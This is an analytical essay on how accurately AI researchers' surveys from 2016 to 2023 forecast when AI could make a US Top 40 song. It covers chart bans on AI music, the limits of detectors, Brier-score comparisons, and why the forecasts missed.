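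Record companies then pushed for general rules. On 29 July, 11 of them, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed that charts exclude a recording made with generative AI unless it meets six conditions:

- The AI service is "properly authorised and lawful".
- The recording is "substantially human made".
- There is no sign of stream or chart manipulation.
- The recording complies with the law, including on copyright and personality rights.
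- Releasing it doesn't breach the AI service's own terms.
- Streaming services tell listeners about the AI, where laws or industry standards require it.

The next day IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, began applying these conditions to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is working with national groups to extend them to 24 more countries, including Germany, France and Sweden but not the US or the UK.

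Some of the conditions have little to do with how much of the song a person made. Only a small minority of AI music tools are licensed by the music industry, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026), so a song that people mostly wrote and performed could fail because they used an unlicensed tool. Complete Music Update also doubted that charts could enforce the licensing condition, since artists would have to list every tool they had used.

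#### Australia

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) announced its version on 25 August, starting with the chart dated 31 August. The ARIA (2026) chart code excludes recordings that "are not substantially human created", including any for which AI generated all or "the primary portion of the creative elements". ARIA can also remove a song from past charts and adjust the old positions.

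Eligibility for ARIA's charts usually depends on the lead vocal and main instruments. A song is ineligible if its lead vocal or any key instrumental part is AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*. ARIA allows AI backing vocals under a human singer, AI mastering and AI drum machines. McGuirk reported that ARIA also requires that humans wrote the song. ARIA has not so far adopted the condition about authorised AI services.

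By these standards "Like a Prayer", with its AI vocals and drums, would be ineligible. The original "I Run" is harder to classify because AI altered a human singer's voice.

ARIA describes its charts as ranking "the popularity of recorded music in Australia", but they can no longer do that for AI songs. Since the change, a song may be missing because ARIA excluded it, even if enough people bought or streamed it to chart.

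#### The US and the UK

Billboard has not kept AI songs off its charts simply for being AI. For example, it listed "Rubberz". Billboard relies on Deezer's detector, so which songs it counts as AI depends on what the software detects in the audio.

Billboard kept "I Run" off the Hot 100. Songfacts' *I Run* attributes this to the song's use of AI, but Complex's *HAVEN.'s Viral Track "I Run" Embroiled in Charts Controversy Over AI Speculation* quotes Billboard's own explanation, which concerns songs in "active legal disputes related to copyright infringement". The Official Charts Company, which compiles the main UK charts, suspended the song when it was in the top ten of the midweek update. It similarly cited its policy against music "believed to potentially be infringing". That policy doesn't define an AI song, because it applies to human music as well.

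So the US chart is still open to AI songs that avoid legal trouble, but it would stop being a usable test if Billboard adopted the record companies' conditions. A song that clearly met the survey's wording would not be "substantially human made", so it could reach the Top 40 only if nobody found out how it was made. Billboard isn't on IFPI's list, but Complete Music Update expects chart compilers to be keen to comply, because many belong to record industry groups or have record companies as clients.

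### Could AI songs be charting in secret?

Bans give artists a reason to hide their use of AI, and hiding it is fairly easy. The labelling scheme that the industry announced on 10 July is voluntary. Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI content, and the AI tags that Spotify began testing in April appear only when an artist discloses AI use. Deezer is among the few services that check the audio themselves.

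A detector identifies traces that a generator leaves in the sound. It can be very useful for checking a song that already seems suspicious, as with "Rubberz", but it is less useful for screening a whole chart. Suppose 500 new songs enter the Top 40 in a year, one of them is secretly AI-made, and the detector catches it. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of human songs, it will flag about five of those, so each flagged song has about a 17% chance of being the AI-made one. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 human songs, that chance rises to about 95%. Screening a chart therefore depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags professionally produced human songs, and on how often it misses songs from generators that are new to it.

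Even a perfect audio detector couldn't establish who wrote the song. Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, points out in his Hypebot article that a chord progression or a verse has no acoustic fingerprint. The labelling scheme leaves out lyrics and composition "at this point", although Apple Music already has a tag for them. When the Swedish chart excluded Jacub's song, the team behind it defended the writing rather than the recording, describing themselves as human songwriters and producers. No software could check that claim, but drafts, project files and the AI company's records would be better evidence, if people kept them and agreed to share them.

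This blind spot is less serious than it looks for the Top 40 milestone, because the survey's wording excludes songs that AI wrote but people performed.

### Does the chart give a date that is too early or too late?

Bad luck, weak promotion, listeners' reluctance, takedowns and bans all delay the first AI hit beyond the point when AI could have written one. Secrecy also makes the recorded date too late, because a song can chart without being recognized as AI-written. If such a song has already reached the Top 40, AI has met the milestone even on the reading that requires a chart entry.

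Using the chart could also give too early a date. A star's fans, fake streams or curiosity about the technology could push a mediocre AI song into the Top 40. A cover could get there because of a tune someone else wrote, and a detector could mistake a human song for an AI one. The most likely mistake is probably crediting AI with a song whose words, melody or voice came largely from a person.

For now, the chart is much more likely to show AI's ability too late than too early. Chart companies excluded "I Run" and "Jag vet, du är inte min" when both had large audiences. People did much of the work on at least the first, but a fully AI-made song could have been excluded too. Fake streams or misattributed human work could make AI seem capable too early, but no song that has reached the US Top 40 has yet caused either problem for the milestone. Fame and promotion can help an AI song chart, but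 they help human hits too. If a weak song by a famous rapper can reach the Top 40, an AI song of the same quality is good enough by the same standard, at least with the same rapper's name on it.

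## How accurate were the forecasts?

If the milestone means that AI is able to make such a song, the 2016 forecasts were too late. The median researcher who gave dates was about one to three years too late, and the median researcher who gave probabilities was more than ten years too late. If the milestone means a song on the chart, only the earliest date from the 2016 forecasts has passed, and it was too early. The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 were no closer than the 2016 ones, although researchers had seen six or seven more years of progress.

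### How far off were the dates?

The listening tests and product releases suggest that an AI-written Top 40 song became feasible in 2023 or 2024. Mid-2025 is a better estimate if generators only reached the standard in 2026, or if one ignores the year that the survey allows a lab to build the system.

A hit in South Korea provides a later limit. "The Adult I Dreamed Of," a rock ballad by MEOMURU, topped the Top 100 of the streaming service Melon on 13 November 2026, according to *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026). Two people wrote the lyrics, generated the melody, arrangement and vocals with Suno, and then refined them. Because of their work, the song doesn't clearly meet the survey's wording, but a song made only from prompts couldn't have charted there because Melon rejects such tracks. The main reason for doubt was AI singing, and these vocals were good enough for a number one on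 Korea's most closely watched chart. A reader who wants proof from a mass audience could use the song's release date, 23 June 2026, as the limit.

The table shows the date when each forecast reached 50% minus the date when the task became feasible, in years rounded to the nearest half. A plus sign means the forecast was too late, and a minus sign means it was too early. The 2022 and 2023 rows are estimates that could be off by about a year.

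| Forecast (50% date) | Feasible mid-2023 | Feasible mid-2024 | Feasible mid-2025 | Feasible June 2026 | Chart reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, fixed probabilities (mid-2026) | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 so far |
| 2016, aggregate (late 2027) | +4.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | not due |
| 2016, fixed years (mid-2036) | +13 | +12 | +11 | +10 | not due |
| 2022, fixed probabilities (mid-2027) | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | not due |
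| 2022, aggregate (about 2030) | +6.5 | +5.5 | +4.5 | +3.5 | not due |
| 2023, aggregate (late 2028) | +5.5 | +4.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | not due |

Changing the candidate date moves a forecast's error by three years at most. Changing the framing of the 2016 question moves it by ten.

The last column is a harsh test because these surveys, unlike the 2019 survey, didn't ask when a song would chart. The 2019 survey's median date in the fixed-probabilities framing was early 2025, already more than a year and a half too early. In the fixed-years framing, the median researcher gave a 15% chance of a hit by late 2024, which looks sensible now.

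### What does the Brier score add?

An error in years ignores how confident the researchers were. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* that someone gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

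The ten-year period in the 2016 survey's question ended in mid-2026. The median answer in the fixed-years framing was a 27.5% chance that AI could make such a song by then. If it could, the Brier score is (0.275 − 1)², or about 0.53. The aggregate forecast gave a 25% chance by late 2020 and a 50% chance by late 2027, which implies roughly 46% by mid-2026.

| 2016 forecast for mid-2026 | Score if met | Score if not met |
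|---|---|---|
| Fixed years, 27.5% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Fixed probabilities, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aggregate, about 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The fixed-years answer scored much worse than a coin toss on the capability reading but very well on the chart reading. The 50% answer scores 0.25 on both, even though it has the smallest error in years. A reader who is unsure whether AI had met the milestone can weight the two columns by how likely each reading's outcome is. The fixed-years answer has a better expected score than the 50% answer only if the chance that AI had met the milestone by mid-2026 is below about 39%. Evidence from listening tests, and now from Korea, suggests the chance is much higher.

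Asking different experts would have mattered much less. The 2019 respondents' answers imply a probability of about 30% for mid-2026, which would score 0.49 or 0.09. Replacing the people therefore changes the score by 0.04 at most, while switching the framing changes it by up to 0.28 and switching the reading by up to 0.45. (The 2019 question was also harder, so the two groups may have differed by more than this.)

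The other dates in the 2016 survey help to separate the two framings. A task that was feasible by 2026 will also be feasible in 2036 and 2066, so on the capability reading, forecasts for those years can already be scored. In the fixed-years framing, the probabilities were 27.5% by 2026, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2066, which give an average Brier score of 0.26. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median researcher gave 10% by 2021, 50% by 2026 and 90% by 2036, for an average of 0.09.

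But that Brier score of 0.09 would be the same if the task had become feasible at any time between 2021 and 2036. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this problem by applying the Brier score to every possible date and adding up the results. The total is in years, and for a forecaster who names a single date with certainty, it equals the number of years between that date and the actual one. If the task became feasible in mid-2024, the curves fitted earlier to the 2016 medians score about 1.7 years for fixed probabilities and 7.6 years for fixed years.

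### How did the rest of the 2016 forecasts do?

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore scored all 32 of its tasks. He subtracted a year to allow for the survey's definition of "feasible", so he compared what labs had publicly achieved with what researchers had forecast for five and a half years after the survey. He used only the fixed-probabilities medians because none of the fixed-years dates had arrived.

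Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability that the median researcher had given, instead of fitting curves. For the Top 40 song, that was 10% at five years. He judged that AI had not met the milestone, so this forecast added a penalty of only 0.01. None of the candidate dates above changes that judgment.

He counted ten tasks as met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that researchers had expected about nine. His verdicts divide up like this:

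| Median forecast for 5.5 years | Tasks | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the probabilities implied, though the groups are small. The overall Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have been 0.26 if researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to arrive 1.5 times sooner. He found no sign that researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

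Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than forecast in text and code and slower in games and robotics. The four tasks that AI didn't achieve despite forecasts of at least 50% were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. The six it achieved despite forecasts below 50% included writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions and explaining moves in a game. Those six account for about 70% of the total penalty, partly because Levermore rounded all six forecasts down to 10%.

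#### Is 0.21 a good score?

This accuracy is typical of forecasts about AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself 0.22 and called it "slightly better than chance." These forecasters answered different questions, some probably much easier than others, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

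Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is a fair benchmark, and 0.21 is only modestly better. A commenter on Levermore's analysis objected that random guessing would score 0.25, but withdrew the point after Levermore replied that choosing at random between 10%, 50% and 90% would average 0.36. Someone who knew that ten tasks would happen, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving every task a 31% chance.

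In another test of whether researchers knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled the forecasts between tasks at random, and the score worsened to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and the draw seems to have been unlucky, because the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Researchers' sense of which tasks were easier therefore improved the score by around 0.05 rather than 0.10.

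#### Disputes over the verdicts

Other commenters disagreed with particular verdicts. Levermore had counted the StarCraft milestone as met. He changed his mind because DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had beaten 99.8% of human players, had not clearly beaten the best. He also accepted that AI could now explain its moves in a game. The two changes raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Someone else argued that the Python task shouldn't count, because the survey allowed the system only a specification and some examples, while OpenAI's Codex had trained on public code. Levermore thought the restriction applied to the system's use, not its training, but he wasn't sure. Rejecting the task would have improved the experts' score to 0.19. Accepting a high-school essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared just after his cut-off, would have worsened it to 0.24, as would a different verdict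 on the Top 40 song. A single disputed verdict therefore changes the score by more than half of the experts' advantage over answering 50%.

A broader objection was that labs may never have tried some of the unmet tasks. One reader thought Angry Birds looked easy and suspected that labs had lost interest in it. Levermore agreed. His quick guess was a 40–50% chance that labs could have achieved two of four unmet tasks if they had started a year earlier: Angry Birds, an Atari task, laundry, and Go with limited practice.

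Another reader proposed scoring the fixed-years answers too, by assuming the same chance of success every year. For the Top 40 song, this converts a 27.5% chance within ten years to about 16% within five and a half, which gives a penalty of 0.03. The choice of framing would therefore hardly have mattered for the song in 2023, and it increased the penalty substantially only as the event got close.

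### Were the later forecasts worse?

The most serious objection to the 2022 survey came from a commenter who had independently found the 2016 forecasts well calibrated. He thought the new ones were "total garbage", because researchers had put several milestones five years away that ChatGPT met within months, and he suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Levermore replied that some of the changes in the forecasts looked reasonable, including a shorter wait for the Top 40 song. But he agreed that researchers were still forecasting a wait for many tasks he considered already achieved. He thought that if he was right about those tasks, the researchers knew little about recent developments in AI.

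The forecast for the Top 40 song fits this criticism. The next table shows the forecast wait divided by the actual wait, so 1 is a perfect forecast and 2 means researchers expected the wait to be twice as long as it was.

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Ratio if feasible mid-2024 | Ratio if feasible mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, fixed probabilities | 10 years | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2016, aggregate | 11.4 years | 1.4 | 1.3 |
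| 2022, fixed probabilities | about 5 years | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2022, aggregate | about 7.5 years | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 2023, aggregate | about 5 years | 7 | 3 |

If the task became feasible in mid-2023, the 2023 respondents were forecasting something that labs could already do.

Ratios make the same error look larger for forecasts made closer to the event, since two years is small against a ten-year wait and large against a one-year wait. But the 2022 and 2023 aggregates were also further off in years than the 2016 aggregate, and this holds for any arrival date before late 2027. The 2016 aggregate date was about a year closer than the 2023 one.

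The probabilities support a similar conclusion. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 aggregate forecast and found a 25% chance of a hit by late 2020 and a 75% chance by 2043. Every candidate date falls within this range, which is wider than the one from curves fitted to the medians because it also reflects disagreement between respondents. If the 2023 aggregate had the same shape but reached 50% in five years, it would have passed 25% around September 2025. A hit in 2024 would then be a mild surprise, since about a quarter of outcomes should fall in the earliest quarter of a good forecast's distribution.

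The claim that the later surveys were worse is weaker, because the 2016 sample was small, the later dates are estimates, and the 2016 and 2023 aggregate forecasts differ by only about a year. A safer conclusion is that the forecasts didn't improve. That is still a poor result, since a forecast made months before an event should normally be much closer than one made eight years before. The 2023 respondents would be right if AI still can't make a Top 40 song and learns to around 2028, but that is hard to reconcile with a number one in Korea.

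### What can one milestone show about calibration?

Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. If researchers give 27.5% to a hundred unrelated events, about 27 or 28 should happen, so one of them happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. On the capability reading, the outcome favours someone who said 50% over someone who said 27.5% by a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now put about 65% on the more optimistic one being the better guide. If the less optimistic forecaster had said 1%, the ratio would be 50 to 1, so a single milestone can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast.

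It would take about 16 independent milestones, each with a forecast of 27.5%, to tell with reasonable confidence whether such milestones are met 27.5% of the time, as forecast, or 50% of the time. The survey has 32 tasks, but they aren't independent. Several of those that Levermore counted as met involve answering questions or writing text, and most of these were met at about the same time because of the same advance in language models.

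An accurate aggregate also doesn't mean that the individual forecasters were accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents often gave very different answers, so only a limited number can have been close to the truth. They took the framing effects as further evidence against accuracy, but add that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Four people gave dates for the Top 40 song in both 2016 and 2019. Their 2016 dates were as much as 29 years apart, so they can't all have been nearly right.

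## Why did the forecasts miss where they did?

The 2016 forecasts and the later ones probably missed for different reasons. In 2016, the median date researchers gave was about one to three years too late, and a small sample and answers in round numbers could alone produce an error of that size. In 2022 and 2023, many respondents seem not to have known what AI could already do. More broadly, researchers underestimated how soon AI would produce convincing text, speech and music.

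### Did researchers know what AI could already do?

If respondents hadn't kept up with work outside their own area, they would be likely to give future dates for some tasks AI had already done, and they did. A clear case is beating professional game testers at every Atari game, which Zhang and colleagues count as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the task still ranks 22nd of 39, two places after the Top 40 song and four before the best-selling novel. That puts its 50% date between 2028 and 2030. In 2019, researchers had expected it by about 2023, so the forecast moved at least five years later even though a lab had done the task in the meantime.

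Agent57 played only a standard set of 57 Atari games, which a strict reader could object to. That limitation might explain some of the answers, but probably not such a long delay.

The way the survey collects answers also makes respondents look less informed than they are. In the fixed-years framing, the earliest date they are asked about is ten years away. Someone who knows that AI can already do a task can only answer 100% for that date, and the fitted curve can then cross 50% anywhere within those ten years. This could make the forecast for a finished task a few years too late, but it can't be the whole explanation. The fixed-probabilities framing lets people answer "0 years", and Levermore still found medians above zero in the raw 2022 answers for many tasks he considered done.

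The questionnaire may also have contributed to the errors. In 2023 it still described the state of the art from the time of the first survey. One item states that "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples" to recognise an object, and cites a paper from 2015. The note on LEGO-building robots cites one from 2016. Neither song item has such a note, so respondents had to rely on what they knew about AI music.

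The Atari case also suggests that the researchers' gap in knowledge wasn't limited to subjects far from their field, like music. Game-playing systems are a mainstream topic at the conferences where they had published. In autumn 2019, the median researcher in the fixed-years framing gave a 10% chance that AI would master the Atari games within a year, and AI did so about six months later.

Respondents' outdated knowledge of AI music matters most in explaining the 2023 forecast. By the time of that survey, Google and Meta had both shown systems that turned written descriptions into music, and a researcher who had heard them might have expected good full songs in two years instead of five. Outdated knowledge can't explain the 2016 forecast, because no lab had an impressive song generator then for respondents to overlook.

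### Did they think the song had to sell?

"Good enough to reach the US Top 40" sets a standard of quality, but some respondents may have forecast an actual hit. If so, they should have given the Top 40 song a later date than a similar task that doesn't mention a chart. The Taylor Swift song is the natural comparison, and in 2023 it ranks nine places earlier. That fits the explanation, although nine places in the middle of the list probably amount to only about a year.

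The best-seller item uses almost the same phrase, "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list". It ranks 26th, while a good high-school history essay ranks second. A novel is much longer and harder to write than a school essay, so the gap in rank doesn't show that respondents were thinking about sales.

The 2019 survey comes closer to a proper test, because it required both the song and the novel to succeed in the market. If earlier respondents had been thinking only about quality, the new wording should have made both forecast dates later. The song's date stayed at the start of 2028 and the novel's moved almost 15 years earlier, when both are calculated with the 2016 method. Respondents may have assumed from the beginning that the song had to chart, or they may not have noticed the change. Progress in AI between the surveys could also have offset any delay caused by the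 new wording.

The Taylor Swift forecast is better evidence against this explanation. A song can be indistinguishable from her work without selling any copies, so respondents had no reason to allow for record labels or radio stations. Yet their 2016 aggregate date for it was early 2027, only a few months before their date for the Top 40 song. If AI could write a song of Top 40 standard in 2024 or 2025, it could probably imitate a particular singer at about the same time. By late 2025, many listeners had mistaken the altered voice on "I Run" for Jorja Smith's, though people wrote and sang that song. So the Taylor Swift forecast was probably too late by about as much as the Top 40 forecast, even though it didn't depend on commercial success.

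The forecasts of respondents who did mean an actual hit weren't too late, because no AI-made song is known to have reached the Top 40.

### Did they expect music to need its own breakthrough?

Jukebox used the same type of neural network as OpenAI's language models, and later song generators borrowed diffusion from image generators. A researcher who expected music generators to share methods with text and image generators would have predicted an earlier hit whenever either of those improved, while one who thought music needed separate inventions would have changed the forecasts for text but not the one for music.

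Comparing the forecasts for the song and the novel gives a rough test. The table shows the aggregate forecast of how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of each, using the 2016 method throughout.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 11.4 years | 8.2 years | about 5 years |
| Best-selling fiction | 33 years | 15 years | 6 or 7 years |

From 2016 to 2019, the forecast wait for the novel fell by more than half and the wait for the song by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change for the novel may reflect advances in transformer-based language models. OpenAI had used a transformer to write four-minute pieces of music a few months before the 2019 survey, but the wait for the song didn't fall as much. From 2019 to 2023, the wait for the novel again fell by a larger proportion than the wait for the song.

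This is what one would expect if researchers treated music as a separate problem. But only 27 people answered the question about the novel in 2016 and 35 in 2019. The first forecast for the novel may also have been much further off than the one for the song, and would have fallen sharply whatever happened in music. That could explain some of the difference between the two.

The results from 2022 and 2023 give no sign that researchers ignored music while revising their forecasts for text. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the predicted wait for the Top 40 song shortened by 2.64 years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 2.25 years for answering open-ended factual questions and 1.24 years for the history essay. These figures are imprecise, and the essay forecast had less room to fall because it was already short.

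The most likely version of this explanation is that in 2016 almost nobody knew that one family of methods would work for text, pictures, speech and songs, so researchers had little reason to expect progress in one area to speed up the others. Even a respondent who understood every existing music system could have missed this.

### Did other kinds of AI media arrive early too?

The surveys include three other tasks in which AI produces something for people to read, watch or listen to. The voice-actor task requires a recording of a written passage that an expert listener can't tell from a human reading. The video task requires a system to watch a short video, build a 3D model of the scene and make a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle. The third task is to write a novel or short story.

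| Milestone | Median wait in 2016 (fixed probabilities) | Place in 2023, of 39 | Wait shortened, 2022 to 2023 | The 2016 date now looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-actor recording | 10 years | 6th | 1.9 years | a few years too late |
| Taylor Swift song | 10 years | 11th | 2.4 years | probably too late |
| Video from a new angle | 10 years | 19th | 1.9 years | probably too late |
| Top 40 song | 10 years | 20th | 2.6 years | one to three years too late |
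| Best-selling fiction | 30 years | 26th | 6.1 years | more than a decade too late |

The voice-actor task is the one most similar to the song task. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that AI might already be able to do it, though they knew of no one who had tested a recent system against that exact standard. If they were right, the 2016 median was about four years too late, a larger error than the one for the song. The 2019 respondents did much better, with a median forecast of three years, or autumn 2022. AI voices have improved since 2022, and in November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song with AI vocals, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Singing is harder to fake than reading aloud, so the spoken task is probably feasible now.

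The forecast for the video item was probably too late, but it is unclear by how much. In 2020, six years before the median date from the first survey, researchers introduced neural radiance fields, which build a 3D model of a still scene from photographs and show it from new angles. But the survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the one in the original video. The system would have to invent rooms or corners that the camera never saw, and a scene with moving people is harder still.

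The first forecast for the novel looks too late whether or not AI can write a best-seller today. The median wait of 30 years gave 2046. If AI first writes a best-seller in 2030, as the 2023 respondents expected, that forecast will have been about 16 years too late. It could be nearly right only if the later researchers were far too optimistic, and so far they have tended to be too pessimistic about how soon AI would do tasks like this.

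The forecast for music was therefore too late, like others for generated media, though its error was among the smaller ones. AI also wrote simple code and answered open-ended questions earlier than forecast, so the pattern isn't limited to media. As with songs, speech and novels, people had already put huge numbers of examples of these tasks online, and a system could learn from them without moving anything in the physical world. Folding laundry has neither advantage, and researchers' forecast for it was too early.

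### How much comes from round answers and a small sample?

If researchers gave "ten years" as a stock answer, their forecasts should be too long for some tasks and too short for others. The median forecast for the Atari games was also ten years, and AI took less than four. The forecast for StarCraft was another round number, five years, and Levermore judged that AI still hadn't met that milestone after more than six.

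A stock answer can therefore explain why a forecast is imprecise, but not why so many of the media forecasts were late. A stock answer also means the researchers deserve limited credit for coming close on the Top 40 song.

Stock answers of "ten years" became less common, or at least less visible, in the 2019 survey. Only five of its 22 tasks had a median of exactly ten years, and the median for the hit song had fallen to 5.5 years. If respondents had repeated "ten years", the forecast date would have become a year later with every year that passed.

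Sampling error is a more serious problem for the 2016 figure, because only 20 people gave dates for the Top 40 song. A quarter of them gave AI a 50% chance of producing one within about six years, and another quarter thought it would take 20 years or more to reach that chance. With a sample of 20, those two values are also close to the ends of a 95% confidence interval for the median, so the median for all eligible researchers could plausibly have been anywhere from mid-2022 to mid-2036. Every likely date for AI reaching Top 40 standard falls inside that range, so the data can't show that the field as a whole predicted too late a date.

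The probabilities are just as uncertain. In the other framing, 18 respondents gave AI a median 27.5% chance of success by 2026, but the mean was 42%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 12% to 78%. Replacing a few respondents could have made the forecast look good instead of poor.

The way forecasts are averaged can make the error look even larger. If AI reached the standard in mid-2024, the 2016 aggregate date was about three and a half years late by the original method, but more than 14 years late by the method Zhang and colleagues preferred. The extra eleven years come only from averaging the same forecasts differently.

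Chance and averaging are not enough to explain why the 2023 forecast missed. It was probably too late by three and a half to five and a half years. Around 250 people answered, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the sampling error at about two years either way.

### Would trained forecasters have done better?

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. They cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and by Savage and colleagues on technology forecasts, as evidence that specialists often predict poorly. Few respondents regularly thought about AI timelines, and in 2023 only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when AI would outperform people at every task.

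If a lack of forecasting skill caused the miss, practiced forecasters should do clearly better on questions about AI, but the evidence that they do is weak. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes two earlier analyses of Metaculus, a website where many users forecast regularly. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that users expected faster progress than occurred. A March 2023 analysis found that their predictions were less accurate on some AI questions than on the site's questions in general.

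Metaculus disputed the second result. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the poor score in that analysis, 0.237, came from only a small subset of the site's AI questions, and the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Even so, the site's score for all its yes-or-no AI questions was almost the same as the researchers' score for the 2016 survey. That gives no reason to think practised forecasters would have anticipated AI music.

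A strong forecasting record doesn't protect people from the same kind of mistake either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions a 2025 study in which both biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) greatly underestimated how much AI could help with biological tasks. The ideal comparison would be superforecasters' answers to the Top 40 question from 2016, but none seem to exist.

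The effect of the researchers' lack of expertise in pop music is harder to test, because it could have pushed the forecast either way. An outsider might expect AI to write a hit soon because hits seem to follow a formula, or much later because a great chorus seems to need a human life behind it. The 2023 survey offers some evidence that the second view wasn't especially common. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that AI could fully automate, respondents gave 39 answers in arts, entertainment, sport and media, and 91 in computing and mathematics, their own field.

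A record producer would have known more about what makes a song good enough to be a hit, but in 2016 the main uncertainty was how quickly machine learning would improve. AI researchers were probably in a better position to predict that, though not a good one.

### Are some questions about AI easier to forecast?

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many with some AI experience, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question.

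| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
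| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, which are standard tests with a published score. They did much worse on the two questions about the wider world. The companies earned almost twice as much as they expected, and public concern rose far less than they expected. Epoch AI suggests one reason was a shortage of good data to extrapolate from.

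The song question is more like the second group. Nobody publishes a yearly score for how close AI is to writing a hit, so a researcher in 2016 had no trend to extend. The forecast also depended on human taste, which has no fixed set of correct answers. Comparing it with one-year benchmark forecasts makes benchmarks look somewhat more predictable than they are, because extending a trend for 12 months is much easier than for ten years.

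Out-of-date information also explains part of the error on the revenue question. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, based on old figures for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct baseline, their forecast would have been about $22 billion. That would have removed only about 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating how fast revenue would grow.

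Forecasters thought companies might be reluctant to report high Cybench scores that made their models look dangerous. This lowered their forecast, but it was a prediction about company behavior rather than AI capability. Respondents could make the same mistake on the Top 40 question if they consider whether a label would release the song.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate overall. Some of the best forecasters were also too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of the project's staff came tenth out of 413 and still overestimated progress on the software benchmark by more than most. Greater optimism would have improved forecasts about the Top 40 song, but it doesn't reliably improve forecasts in general.

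### Does hindsight exaggerate the miss?

One fair defense of the researchers is that the song gets attention because AI music became a big story. Few people look back at the forecast for folding laundry, which was too early. If people pick a task because AI did it sooner than expected, its forecast will look too cautious, even if the forecasts as a whole were not.

Across the whole list of tasks, both the 2016 and 2019 forecasts were too optimistic, but neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues added up the probabilities that the 2016 respondents had given to a set of tasks being done by the start of 2022. The total implied that about four would be done, with a plausible range from one to seven, and they judged that two were. For the 2019 respondents, the expected number was 1.65 and the result was one. The count included only achievements that someone had made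 public, and the team thought several other tasks might already be feasible.

Levermore makes this defence more precise by considering what would have happened if researchers had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. The aggregate date for the Top 40 song would have moved from late 2027 to early 2024, which is probably close to when AI reached the standard. But by his calculation, the 2016 forecasts as a whole would have been less accurate. Nobody could have known in 2016 that the forecast for songs was too late while the one for laundry was too early.

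This defence works well for the 2016 researchers who gave dates. A two-year error on a ten-year forecast is small, especially for a technology that barely existed when they answered. It works less well for those who gave probabilities, which reached even odds in 2036, and it doesn't excuse the 2023 forecast, which had far more evidence behind it and a larger sample. A good average also doesn't help someone who only wanted to know about music, because a forecast that was too early for laundry-folding robots doesn't make one that was too late for songs more accurate.
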